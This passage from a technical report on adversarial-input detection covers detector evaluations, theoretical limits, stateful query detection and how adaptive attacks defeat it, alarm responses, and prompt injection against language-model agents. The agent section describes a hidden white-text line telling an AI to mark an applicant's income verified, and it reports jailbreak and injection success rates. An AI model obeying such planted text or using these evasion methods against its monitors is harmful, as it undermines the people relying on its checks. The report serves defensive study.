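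The table below uses two measures besides the detection rate. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Robust accuracy here is the share of altered inputs that the detector flags or the classifier still gets right.

| Detector | Reported result | Did the attack also target the detector? |
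|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (FeatureLens) | 97.8% to 99.85% accuracy on attacks used in training, 86.17% to 99.6% on others | No |
| Capelli and colleagues (MACS) | AUC of 0.78 to 0.95 | No |
| Wan and Yang (VoteAlign) | 99.97% caught at 0.027% false positives | No |
| *A Few Large Shifts* | 20.72% to 23.39% robust accuracy at 5% false positives | Yes |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far (verifier) | About 21.5% caught at 1% false positives, about 39% at 5% | Yes |

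The datasets and attacks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. The low figures at the bottom come from much harder tests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also directly attacked several detectors based on confidence or activations, and their verifier did substantially better.

The verifier's 21.5% figure applies to CIFAR-10 attacks that limit the largest change to any one pixel value, the type used in its training. An attack that limited the $L_2$ distance instead got past the verifier about 96% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught only 1.4% of these altered images. On STL-10, another image dataset, the same type of attack got past it only 38% of the time.

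How an attack fools the classifier also affects detection. Capelli and colleagues included attacks that barely push an image into the wrong class, leaving the network unsure. Measuring the network's confidence was enough to detect these, with an AUC of 0.96 on one of the two networks, but the AUC fell to about 0.5 for attacks that produced confident wrong answers. MACS scored at least 0.78 on every attack, although the older feature squeezing method did better on three of the four attacks against that network. On the other network, a newer design, MACS scored higher than feature squeezing on three of the four.

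FeatureLens doesn't need access to the classifier, so it is easy to add to an existing system. Yang and colleagues prove that a straight boundary can separate an unaltered image from its altered version if their 51 statistics differ enough. This result is weaker than it looks, because the proof draws a new boundary for each pair of images, which is possible for any two different points, while a working detector has to use one boundary for all images. By the lemma above, an attack that left all 51 statistics unchanged would also get past FeatureLens, and the published tests don't include an attempt to find such an attack.

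A second classifier can look very effective when the attacker isn't trying to fool it. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a separate detector network reduced the share of altered records that fooled the model from about 70% to between 5% and 8%, but the attacks came from other training runs and didn't target the detector.

More researchers now test their detectors against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker accounts for the detector. Examples are *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between networks, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), and *USAD* (2026), which applies a statistical test to a set of inputs. An adaptive test is reliable only if it searches well for inputs that evade the detector, as the first attempt on the dropout detector showed.

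### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, if computing time didn't matter. This result is a reason to doubt very strong detection claims.

A system with a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an honest input $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly without raising an alarm and, for every altered version of $x$ within $\varepsilon$, either raises an alarm or answers correctly. Tramèr uses such a system to build a classifier that always gives an answer and is correct for every altered version of $x$ within $\varepsilon/2$.

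The classifier receives an altered input $\hat{x}$, which lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the unknown original. If the detector raises no alarm, the classifier returns the system's answer for $\hat{x}$. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for some $x'$ that raises no alarm, and returns the system's answer for $x'$.

The search always finds something, because the original $x$ is within range and raises no alarm. Whatever $x'$ it finds is also close enough to the original:

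$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

Within this distance, the system either raises an alarm or answers correctly. It raises no alarm on $x'$, so its answer there must be correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values. If $\varepsilon$ is 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale, each value can move by up to 4 steps in either direction. That gives nine possibilities per value and up to about $10^{2931}$ pictures to search. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$, but this also requires an impractical search.

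The theorem lets a reader compare a new detector with robust classifiers, which have been tested more thoroughly. The results reported for one CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% robust accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then reach 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks.

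This doesn't prove the claims false, because the implied classifier can use unlimited computing time and existing classifiers can't. Tramèr argues that the comparison is still informative, since robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing time, and the construction needs no extra data. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. One detector had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at a distance of 8/255, and one classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255.

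The test can be applied to VoteAlign, a recent result. If its 99.97% detection rate held for every possible alteration within its limit of 3/255, a slow classifier could resist alterations of up to 1.5/255 while keeping almost all of CLIP's ordinary accuracy, which would be a remarkable advance. Wan and Yang don't claim this, since their attacks target only the classifier, but quoting the 99.97% without that condition would imply it. The same comparison would be useful for *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which claims that altered inputs leave unavoidable inconsistencies and offers theoretical guarantees of detecting them.

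Several kinds of useful detector remain possible despite the theorem. A detector can cover alterations twice as large as the matching classifier can, and it may run quickly even when the classifier would be too slow to use. The theorem concerns the worst alteration within a given distance, whereas many real attackers crop a logo or type a false number without studying the detector. It doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the inequality used in the proof. It also doesn't account for detectors that check outside evidence, such as a payroll record.

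### Attackers and defenders with unequal computing power

Tramèr ignores computing time, but real attackers and defenders have limited amounts of it. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a paper they have since revised, ask what happens when one side has much more than the other. They let the attacker submit any inputs, not just small alterations of honest ones, and define two possible outcomes:

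- A transferable attack is one procedure that makes every defender below a certain size answer mostly wrongly, while none of them can distinguish its inputs from natural ones.
- An adversarial defence is a published model with a rule for flagging inputs. Every attacker below a certain size either fails to fool the model or changes how often the rule flags inputs.

A party's size is the size of the circuit it can run, roughly the number of elementary operations. The main theorem is that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence when the stronger side has size about $S$ and the weaker side has size below about $\sqrt{S}$. Ignoring constants, if the stronger side can run a trillion operations, the weaker side can run fewer than about a million. "Learnable" means that a circuit of size $\sqrt{S}/(4\log S)$ can learn the task from examples.

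The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes a small number of circuits. If the attacker wins, its mixture is the transferable attack. If the defender wins, it can compare its mixture's answers with the learned model's and flag disagreements. This works because two correct classifications of the same input must agree.

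An example with encryption shows how an attack can defeat every defender with limited computing power. Each normal input contains the correct answer in plain text and an encrypted copy, so a model easily learns to read the plain one. The attacker instead encrypts the true label and writes a random answer beside it. A defender without the key can't tell that the two differ, and this requires only that the encryption is secure. Similarly, the lender can't check the income an applicant types if the applicant refuses the payroll lookup.

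The guarantees are quite loose. With one choice of constants, the theorem guarantees either an attack that causes errors on at least 21% of inputs while keeping flag rates within 2 percentage points of normal, or a defence that may still answer 54% of inputs wrongly without flag rates necessarily changing by 0.1 percentage points. Those rates describe a batch of inputs, so a change in them doesn't identify which input is false. The theorem also doesn't establish which outcome applies to a particular task, such as scoring loans.

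Generative tasks, where one question can have many valid answers, are different. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task in which computing after the input arrives gives a strictly stronger defence than any published model with the same training budget. A correct answer must continue a long calculation by a certain number of steps, and can then serve as the next question. An attacker keeps feeding the model's answers back to it until the calculation passes the point that the model's training could reach. Encryption hides how far the calculation has got, so the model can't detect the dangerous questions. A defender who computes after seeing the question can carry out the missing steps.

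In this task, the active defender trains with about $S$ operations, uses roughly $\sqrt{S}$ more to answer, and withstands attackers of size about $S$. Much smaller attackers can defeat any fixed model trained with the same number of operations, as long as that model takes few enough operations to run. Just below the quadratic gap, the task has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence.

This result depends on several cryptographic assumptions: identity-based encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, short proofs of correct computation that reveal nothing else, calculations that parallel processors can't speed up much, and a way to verify a long calculation as it grows. It shows that later computation can help in principle, for a task designed to make it help. Gluch and colleagues cite contrary evidence from practice, a 2022 evaluation of defences that adapt to each input.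 None of the defences tested improved on fixed ones, and all of them needed more computation to produce an answer.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when altered inputs are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are altered, $r$ the share of these that the detector catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

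$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The lender has 200 altered applications among 100,000, so $\pi = 0.002$. A detector with $r = 95\%$ and $f = 1\%$ gives $0.95 \times 200 = 190$ real alarms, alongside the 998 false ones calculated earlier. Only 190 of the 1,188 alarms, or 16%, are real. The table compares this with other detectors, including two with the rates reported for images above:

| Altered inputs caught | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
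|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 190 | 998 | 16% |
| 100% | 1% | 200 | 998 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 190 | 100 | 66% |
| 21.5% (verifier, adaptive attack) | 1% | 43 | 998 | 4% |
| 99.97% (VoteAlign, unaware attacker) | 0.027% | 200 | 27 | 88% |

Cutting the first detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would mean that most of its alarms were for applications that had been altered. Catching every altered application would barely raise that share. The lower false-positive rate would also reduce the time staff need to check alarms, at ten minutes each, from about 198 hours a month to 48.

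Accuracy on a balanced test can hide this problem. Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens on equal numbers of honest and altered images. Suppose a detector is 95% accurate on such a test, wrongly flagging 5% of honest inputs and missing 5% of altered ones. At the lender, it would raise 4,990 false alarms a month and 190 real ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 honest applications, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms a month. Wan and Yang used 100,000 normal test images, enough to measure a rate as low as theirs, and another 50,000 to set the threshold. Their method can limit the chance that the true rate exceeds the target if the normal inputs in use come from the same population as those used to set the threshold. A lender that starts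 advertising to students or surgeons would have to recheck its false-positive rate.

Running the detector on fewer applications can help too. Suppose all 200 altered applications are among the 30,000 without a payroll record. If the lender runs the detector only on those 30,000, and it still flags 95% of altered applications and 1% of unaltered ones, the lender still gets 190 real alarms but only 298 false ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 16% to 39%.

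## Detecting repeated probing and responding to alarms

If one person submits applications with incomes of 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200 dollars, a detector can flag the pattern only if it keeps a record of earlier queries. Researchers call this stateful detection, because the record is the detector's state.

### Why a blind search takes many queries

A black-box attacker can't calculate which change to an input moves the score fastest, and has to find out by experiment. If the service returns scores, the attacker can compare two nearby inputs:

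$$\text{slope in direction } u \approx \frac{h(x+\sigma u)-h(x)}{\sigma}.$$

The step $\sigma$ has to be small, since the slope between two distant inputs is a poor estimate of the slope at either one. Even a small CIFAR-10 image can be changed in many directions, and the slopes change as the attack proceeds. If the service returns only a label, most small steps leave it unchanged, so the attacker has to try many inputs near the point where the label flips.

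In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) ran two label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. Both always succeeded, one after an average of 325,200 queries and the other after an average of 14,720. Later attacks need fewer queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report that one score-based attack needed about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 model.

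Probing a loan form takes even fewer queries. An applicant who starts with an income range of 2,400 to 3,200 dollars and halves it with each attempt finds the lowest approved income to within 25 dollars in five attempts. A detector that waits for hundreds of similar queries would miss this.

### Remembering earlier queries

The detector that Chen and colleagues built keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network, the encoder $E$, turns each picture into 256 numbers. Its training gives a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy similar numbers. For a new query $x$, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ and raises an alarm if their average distance is below a threshold $\tau$:

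$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} \lVert E(x)-E(x_j)\rVert_2 < \tau.$$

They chose $\tau$ so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would raise an alarm. The detector can't react before the 51st query, and it clears the history after each alarm. The two attacks above set off 6,377 and 288 alarms, about one for every 51 queries. If the service closes an account at each alarm, the attacker needs roughly as many accounts as there are alarms.

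Accounts are often cheap, so Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with those from every account. Storing and comparing whole pictures would be too slow, so their system, Blacklight, makes a compact fingerprint of each one:

1. It rounds brightness values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the 255-step scale, which removes tiny changes.
2. It slides a window of 20 values along the picture, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 windows.
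3. It mixes a secret number into each window and computes a hash, a short code from which nobody can recover the values.
4. It sorts the codes numerically and keeps 50 from one end of the list.
5. It raises an alarm if more than 25 of them match the codes of a single earlier query.

Changing one brightness value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average it alters fewer than one of the 50 stored codes. Unrelated pictures share very few codes. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes.

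Blacklight detected all five attacks that Li and colleagues tried on four image datasets, after 2 to 48 queries on average, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who continued after each alarm from the per-account detector succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, because it flagged fewer than 2% of their queries. Blacklight empties its store once a day, but an attacker who stopped at each refusal and resumed the next day would still need about three years to succeed.

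Blacklight's method would suit the lender's payslip photographs with little change. It is harder to apply to the application form, because two strangers with similar incomes who want similar loans produce nearly identical features. The lender has to match applications on details that identify a person or a machine, such as a name and birth date, a bank account or a phone, and then look for an income that changes while the identity stays the same. Couples share phones and brokers file for many clients, so a match is only a reason to look closer.

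### When attackers adapt

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguised each query before sending it. The best of these attacks succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms per success. It set off only 12 with a simpler detector that measured pixel distance, so the encoder helped detect disguised queries. They estimated that if the service remembered each query for 100 hours, an attacker who avoided every alarm would need more than a year to alter one picture.

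Four years later, Feng and colleagues beat this detector and three others. They used each detector's refusals to work out how different two queries had to be to avoid detection, then kept their queries that far apart. For each detector, the table shows the adapted attack that did best, or the one that used the fewest queries where attacks tied. PIHA is another fingerprint detector for images, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier.

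| Detector and data | Success, unmodified | Success, adapted | Average queries, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight, celebrity faces | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 57% | 100% | 615 |

The unmodified attacks stopped at the first refusal, so the middle columns differ more than they would for an attacker who kept trying. Some adapted attacks also did much worse than the best, and one reached only 38% against Blacklight on ImageNet, but an attacker needs only one that works.

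Blacklight increased the number of queries needed for the first attack in the table from about 900 to about 1,500. At the prices commercial image services charged, the extra queries cost less than a dollar, and even the largest increase for any attack was about 18 dollars. The per-account detector did no better, because newer attacks needed so few queries that 2 to 21 accounts were enough. Chen and colleagues had expected attackers to need at least 82.

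Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by loosening its definition of "similar" so that more queries would match. The false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, success rates were still between 63% and 95%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) formally analyzes the trade-off between detection and false positives and derives upper bounds on the detection rates of a general class of these detectors.

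Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to escape it with a second signal. Stills from a security camera resemble each other as closely as attack queries do, and Blacklight flagged nearly all the sequences of stills in their test. However, an attacker chooses each query in light of the last answer, so the model's scores drift in a way that those for camera stills don't. Their detector collects at least 15 similar queries and applies the Ljung-Box test to the $n$ scores:

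$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}.$$

Here $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ queries apart, and a large $Q$ means that earlier scores help predict later ones. The detector flagged all 200 attack sequences and none of the 600 harmless ones.

Adapted attacks also failed against its first stage within 50,000 queries, but Lee and colleagues attacked only 20 pictures from each dataset, and no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. The attacks may also have been too weak, since on CIFAR-10 they failed completely against ordinary Blacklight, which Feng and colleagues had beaten 82% and 98% of the time with the same two types of attack. The drift test would also raise false alarms at the lender, where an honest applicant who keeps lowering the loan amount until it is affordable produces the same steady trend.

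The same pattern has since appeared with language models. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that a detector with memory cut one attack's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9%. Adapted versions of the attacks then reached success rates of up to 100%.

Stateful detection also doesn't detect attackers who don't need to send similar queries. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who will accept any error could send random pictures to a classifier that is 92% accurate and expect a mistake after about 13. A fraud ring with 50 stolen identities is in a similar position, since it doesn't care which of its applications the lender approves.

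### Limiting queries and hiding scores

A rate limit restricts how often someone can use the model, whatever they send. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries against a limit of one a minute, which takes about 167 hours. With $Q$ queries, $a$ accounts and $r$ queries allowed per account each minute, the time in hours is

$$\frac{Q}{60\,r\,a}.$$

Fifty accounts therefore cut the 167 hours to 3.3. The table applies the same limit to some of the attacks above:

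| Attack | Queries | One account | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's example | 10,000 | 167 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Adapted attack on Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 1,540 | 26 hours | 31 minutes |
| Fastest attack on the per-account detector | 67 | 67 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Transfer attack | 0 | No delay | No delay |

A per-account limit is only as effective as the check on who can open an account. OWASP suggests making accounts harder to open, for instance by verifying identity, and adding an overall limit across all users. Fifty accounts each sending one query a minute would be easy to spot at the lender, which normally receives about 2.3 applications a minute. But an overall limit that stops the attack also blocks legitimate applicants while it is in force.

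Almeida suggests much tighter limits where people rarely need to make requests, such as one insurance application a month. At that rate, the five attempts needed to find the lender's income cut-off would take four months. An honest applicant who types 240 instead of 2,400 would also have to wait a month to try again, unless staff can correct the mistake.

Some attacks use changes in a model's confidence scores to decide how to alter an input, and hiding the scores removes that information. In tests by Li and colleagues, one attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 model needed a median of 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 in a version that used only labels. But another label-only attack needed 957. Hiding scores therefore slows attacks that rely on them, but an attacker can switch to one designed to use only labels.

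Even if a lender withholds its scores, applicants can learn about them in other ways. If the lender charges riskier borrowers more, approved applicants can infer their scores from the interest rates they are offered. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and a dishonest applicant who is told "debt payments too high for income" learns which figures to change.

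### Alarms on features and decisions

Some attacks don't show up in any one person's history, so the lender can detect them only in aggregate data. Almeida recommends tracking the distribution of every feature, the raw values that users enter, and the decisions the system makes. Averages can miss an attack because a small number of altered applications barely changes them. If all 200 altered applications overstate income by 800 dollars, average stated income among the 100,000 applications rises by 1.60 dollars.

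Almeida therefore advises plotting the 1st, 10th, 90th and 99th percentiles separately for each group, such as browser and mobile users. These plots would still miss a rise in the number of incomes of 3,200, because that value is in the middle of the range. Counting exact values may work better. If 400 honest applicants a month enter exactly 3,200 and 200 dishonest ones enter it after reading a tip on a web forum, the count rises by half.

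Almeida prefers to base alarms on business decisions rather than scores or features, because attackers aim to change the decision. An altered application needs to move only slightly past the threshold, so approvals can rise sharply while the average score hardly changes. In one of Almeida's examples, an alarm on card purchases alerts staff when the refusal rate over six hours is more than 20% below the rate for the same hours last week. Comparing the same hours allows for normal daily and weekly variation.

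Suppose the lender receives 833 applications in six hours and normally refuses 40% of them, or 333. The alarm goes off when refusals drop below 267, which takes about 67 altered applications that each turn a refusal into an approval. By then the lender has agreed to lend about 400,000 dollars on those applications, at 6,000 dollars each. An alarm on outcomes can't fire earlier, because only successful attacks reduce the number of refusals. A lender that waits a day before paying out can still cancel most of the loans, but a shop that has handed over the goods can't take them back.

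The 200 altered applications the lender actually received, spread evenly over a month, come to fewer than two per six-hour period and would never trigger the alarm. Lowering the trigger from 20% to 10% wouldn't catch them and would cause many more false alarms. With four separate checks a day, chance variation would set off the 10% alarm about 58 times a year, compared with about once in six years at 20%. An advertising campaign that attracts wealthier applicants could set off either alarm.

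### Choosing a response

OWASP advises deciding on responses in advance and matching them to how certain the alarm is and how much harm is possible. Since most alarms are false when altered inputs are rare, an automatic refusal after every alarm would mostly punish honest people. The main options differ in whom they affect:

| Response | Effect on attackers | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
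| Block the query or account | Stops that attempt, but a new account may get round it | Shuts out anyone wrongly flagged |
| Slow down the answers | Stretches a step-by-step search, but not many applications sent at once | Makes people with urgent needs wait |
| Send the case to a person | Exposes lies that documents can disprove | Causes delay and extra paperwork |
| Tighten the decision threshold | Stops changes that only just worked | Refuses people near the old threshold |
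| Switch off a feature | Makes lies about that feature useless | Makes scores less accurate for everyone |
| Suspend the service | Stops everything | Stops everything |

The last three affect every user, so they suit a large attack in progress. For this, Almeida recommends feature flags, which are switches in the software that staff can change without releasing a new version. ("Feature" here means part of the program, not a model input.) A flag can also activate a spare model, trained in advance without the input features that people exploit.

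Lowering the lender's threshold from 0.20 to 0.15 would stop the applicant who types 3,200 and scores 0.17. But if 6,000 honest applicants a month score between 0.15 and 0.20, it would refuse about 200 of them a day to stop about seven altered applications. That isn't justified in an ordinary week, but it might be during an afternoon when hundreds of altered applications arrive.

The lender could switch off stated income by giving everyone without a payroll record the same neutral figure, say 2,600 dollars. The applicant in the running example would then score about 0.215 whatever they typed, and the lender would decline the loan. Someone who truly earns 3,200 dollars and has the same debts would also score about 0.215 and be refused a loan they could afford. Asking for payslips is slower but lets the lender tell these two applicants apart.

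Attackers can also exploit blocking. Sabolić and colleagues describe attackers who mix their queries with ordinary ones so that the defence starts refusing honest users. The lender would face the same risk if it blocked every application from a shared internet address after a few suspicious ones.

### What a refusal reveals

Li and colleagues chose to reject individual queries because wrongly rejecting an honest user's query does little harm compared with wrongly banning the user. But rejections are also the most informative response for an attacker, who learns at once which query was too similar and can adjust the next, a weakness that Feng and colleagues exploited.

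Chen and colleagues suggest delaying bans so that attackers have more trouble telling which query triggered them. They calculate that an immediate ban can reveal about 5.6 bits of information about the encoder, roughly the answers to five or six yes-or-no questions. If the service bans accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, a ban reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, the delay gives the attacker extra queries on each account, so a direct attack may need only half as many accounts.

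The defender could also return random or misleading answers. Feng and colleagues doubt this would work for long, since an attacker could study the pattern of answers. A wrong answer may also be what the attacker wanted. A lender that approved suspicious loan applications at random, for example, would be giving money away.

It is better for the lender to make its response to an alarm look like ordinary business. A request for a payslip reveals little about the detector if the lender also sends one to a random 2% of unflagged applicants, which adds about 2,000 payslips a month. Almeida suggests telling mortgage applicants the outcome some hours later even when it is available immediately. Such a delay reveals the alarm if only flagged applicants have to wait.

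### From confirmed attacks to training data

Almeida considers frequent retraining the only sustainable defence at scale, because writing a new rule for every trick leaves a system that nobody can maintain. Attacks the lender has confirmed become training examples for the next version of the model. To use them, the lender needs to record each case's original entries, computed features, model version, score and alarm, along with the evidence that settled it.

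Only confirmed attacks should be labeled as attacks in the training data, because most of the applications that a detector flags may be honest. A model trained on all of them as attacks would learn to classify ordinary applicants as attackers. An employer's reply that the applicant earns 2,400 dollars settles whether the stated income was true. An applicant who never answers the request for a payslip may have lied, or may have borrowed elsewhere.

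The lender should also store the true income next to the false one. If it trains the model on the false 3,200 and the applicant later defaults, the model learns to overestimate the risk of lending to people who earn 3,200, which harms honest applicants with that income. Defaults take months to appear, so payslip checks give the lender usable examples long before repayment records do.

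## Inputs to language models and agents

The lender can check a monthly income against a rule because a valid income is a number from 0 to 20,000. It can't check an employer's letter this way. Honest letters contain almost any words in almost any order, so nobody can list the permitted values.

Text can also act as an instruction. Suppose the lender's staff read these letters with the help of an agent, a language model that can call software tools. The agent can open an applicant's documents, mark an income as verified and send email. One applicant adds a line of white type to a letter, telling any AI system to mark the income as verified. A person doesn't notice the line, but the model reads it and may carry out the order. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the attacker's text reaches the model through a document, email or web page, as it does here.

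OWASP treats evasion and prompt injection as separate threats. Evasion bypasses a decision, while prompt injection manipulates the behaviour of a generative system. A loan applicant who calls gambling debts "entertainment costs" to get past a text classifier is attempting evasion. One who hides instructions to the model in a line of white type is attempting prompt injection. Either could lead to a bad loan, but evasion only makes the lender's system reach a wrong answer, whereas an injection can trigger any action the agent's tools allow, such as emailing other people's files to a stranger.

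### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the database may run part of that text. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

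The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. David C, a technical director there, argues that language models have nothing like a parameterised query. A model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's letter as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Training or labels can make the model favour the instructions, but they don't enforce a boundary between the instructions and the letter.

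David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He therefore says developers should limit the damage it can do, and should not use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

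### Rules that still work on text

The lender can still normalise characters, as described earlier, and remove text that a person wouldn't see. For example, converting each submitted letter to an image and extracting the words from it removes white text on a white page. The lender can also accept only PDFs and photographs, and limit letters to two pages and loan purposes to 200 characters. These limits leave fewer places to hide text, but they don't stop a visible instruction to verify an income, which takes fewer than ten words.

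Marking the source of each passage is another partial measure. Software puts markers around the applicant's letter, and the developer's instructions explain that marked text is only data. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a version called spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 57.7% to 41.7%, but it also lowered the share of tasks GPT-4o solved when there was no attack, from 83.0% to 71.7%.

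Developers can build the marking into the model by representing data and instructions differently inside it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested two such designs, ASIDE and ISE, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The unmodified model followed instructions in the data 49.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for ASIDE and 14.0% for ISE. However, the share of text that the model wrongly ignored rose from 7.7% to 24.7% with ASIDE and 20.3% with ISE. The lender's agent might therefore skip a legitimate sentence such as "please call our payroll office to confirm".

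Typed fields are much stricter. One model reads the letter and may return only a monthly salary, as a number, and a start date. The agent that acts on the case sees only these two values, not the letter. Neither value can contain an instruction, and both can again be checked with the ordinary rules on type and range. An employer's name is riskier because it is free text, so the lender should match it against a list of known employers.

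The last kind of rule limits what the agent may do after reading. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This principle came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an applicant can't mark an income as verified, so an agent that has read the applicant's letter can't either. It can only recommend that a member of staff do so.

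### Classifiers and perplexity filters

A trained input classifier is a second model that estimates how likely a text is to be an attack. Anthropic uses such classifiers mainly against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants a harmful answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

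*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a later version, which Anthropic ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. It refused 0.05% of queries, which would be 50 of the lender's 100,000 applications. Some of those refusals were probably correct, so the false-refusal rate should be lower. Testers found no single jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

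The low refusal rate comes partly from using two stages. In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a first classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one instead of refusing them. If the first stage flagged 5% of 100,000 honest queries and the second refused 1% of those, 5,000 queries would need extra computing but only 50 would be refused.

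For prompt injection, laboratories mostly publish attack success rates, which don't show how much of the protection comes from a classifier and how much from the model's training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* cites Anthropic's May 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.8, in which 31.5% of attempts against a browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

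An attack is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can try many times. VentureBeat reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Someone who plants text on a public web page gets a new attempt whenever an agent reads it, so they can try more often than an applicant with one letter.

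Classifiers outside the big laboratories can be much more disruptive. The detector that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested on AgentDojo cut attack success to 8.0%, but it halved the share of ordinary tasks solved, from 83.0% to 41.5%. *ActGuard* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of more open-ended tasks under attack, a detector reduced attack success from 51.1% to 1.4% and useful work from 35.4% to 0.9%. Attack success may have fallen partly because the agent did so little.

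An input filter can rewrite the text instead. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that paraphrasing documents stopped more attacks than the classifier Llama Guard 4 on three families of models. The benefit varied by model, and no defence in the study removed the risk in financial documents. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced attack success to zero by having a language model clean every tool's output, with 74.1% of tasks solved. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that a classifier that had stopped every fixed attack let 28.0% succeed once the attacks adapted to it.

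Perplexity filters look for improbable text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, a language model supplies the probability of each token given the earlier ones, and the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

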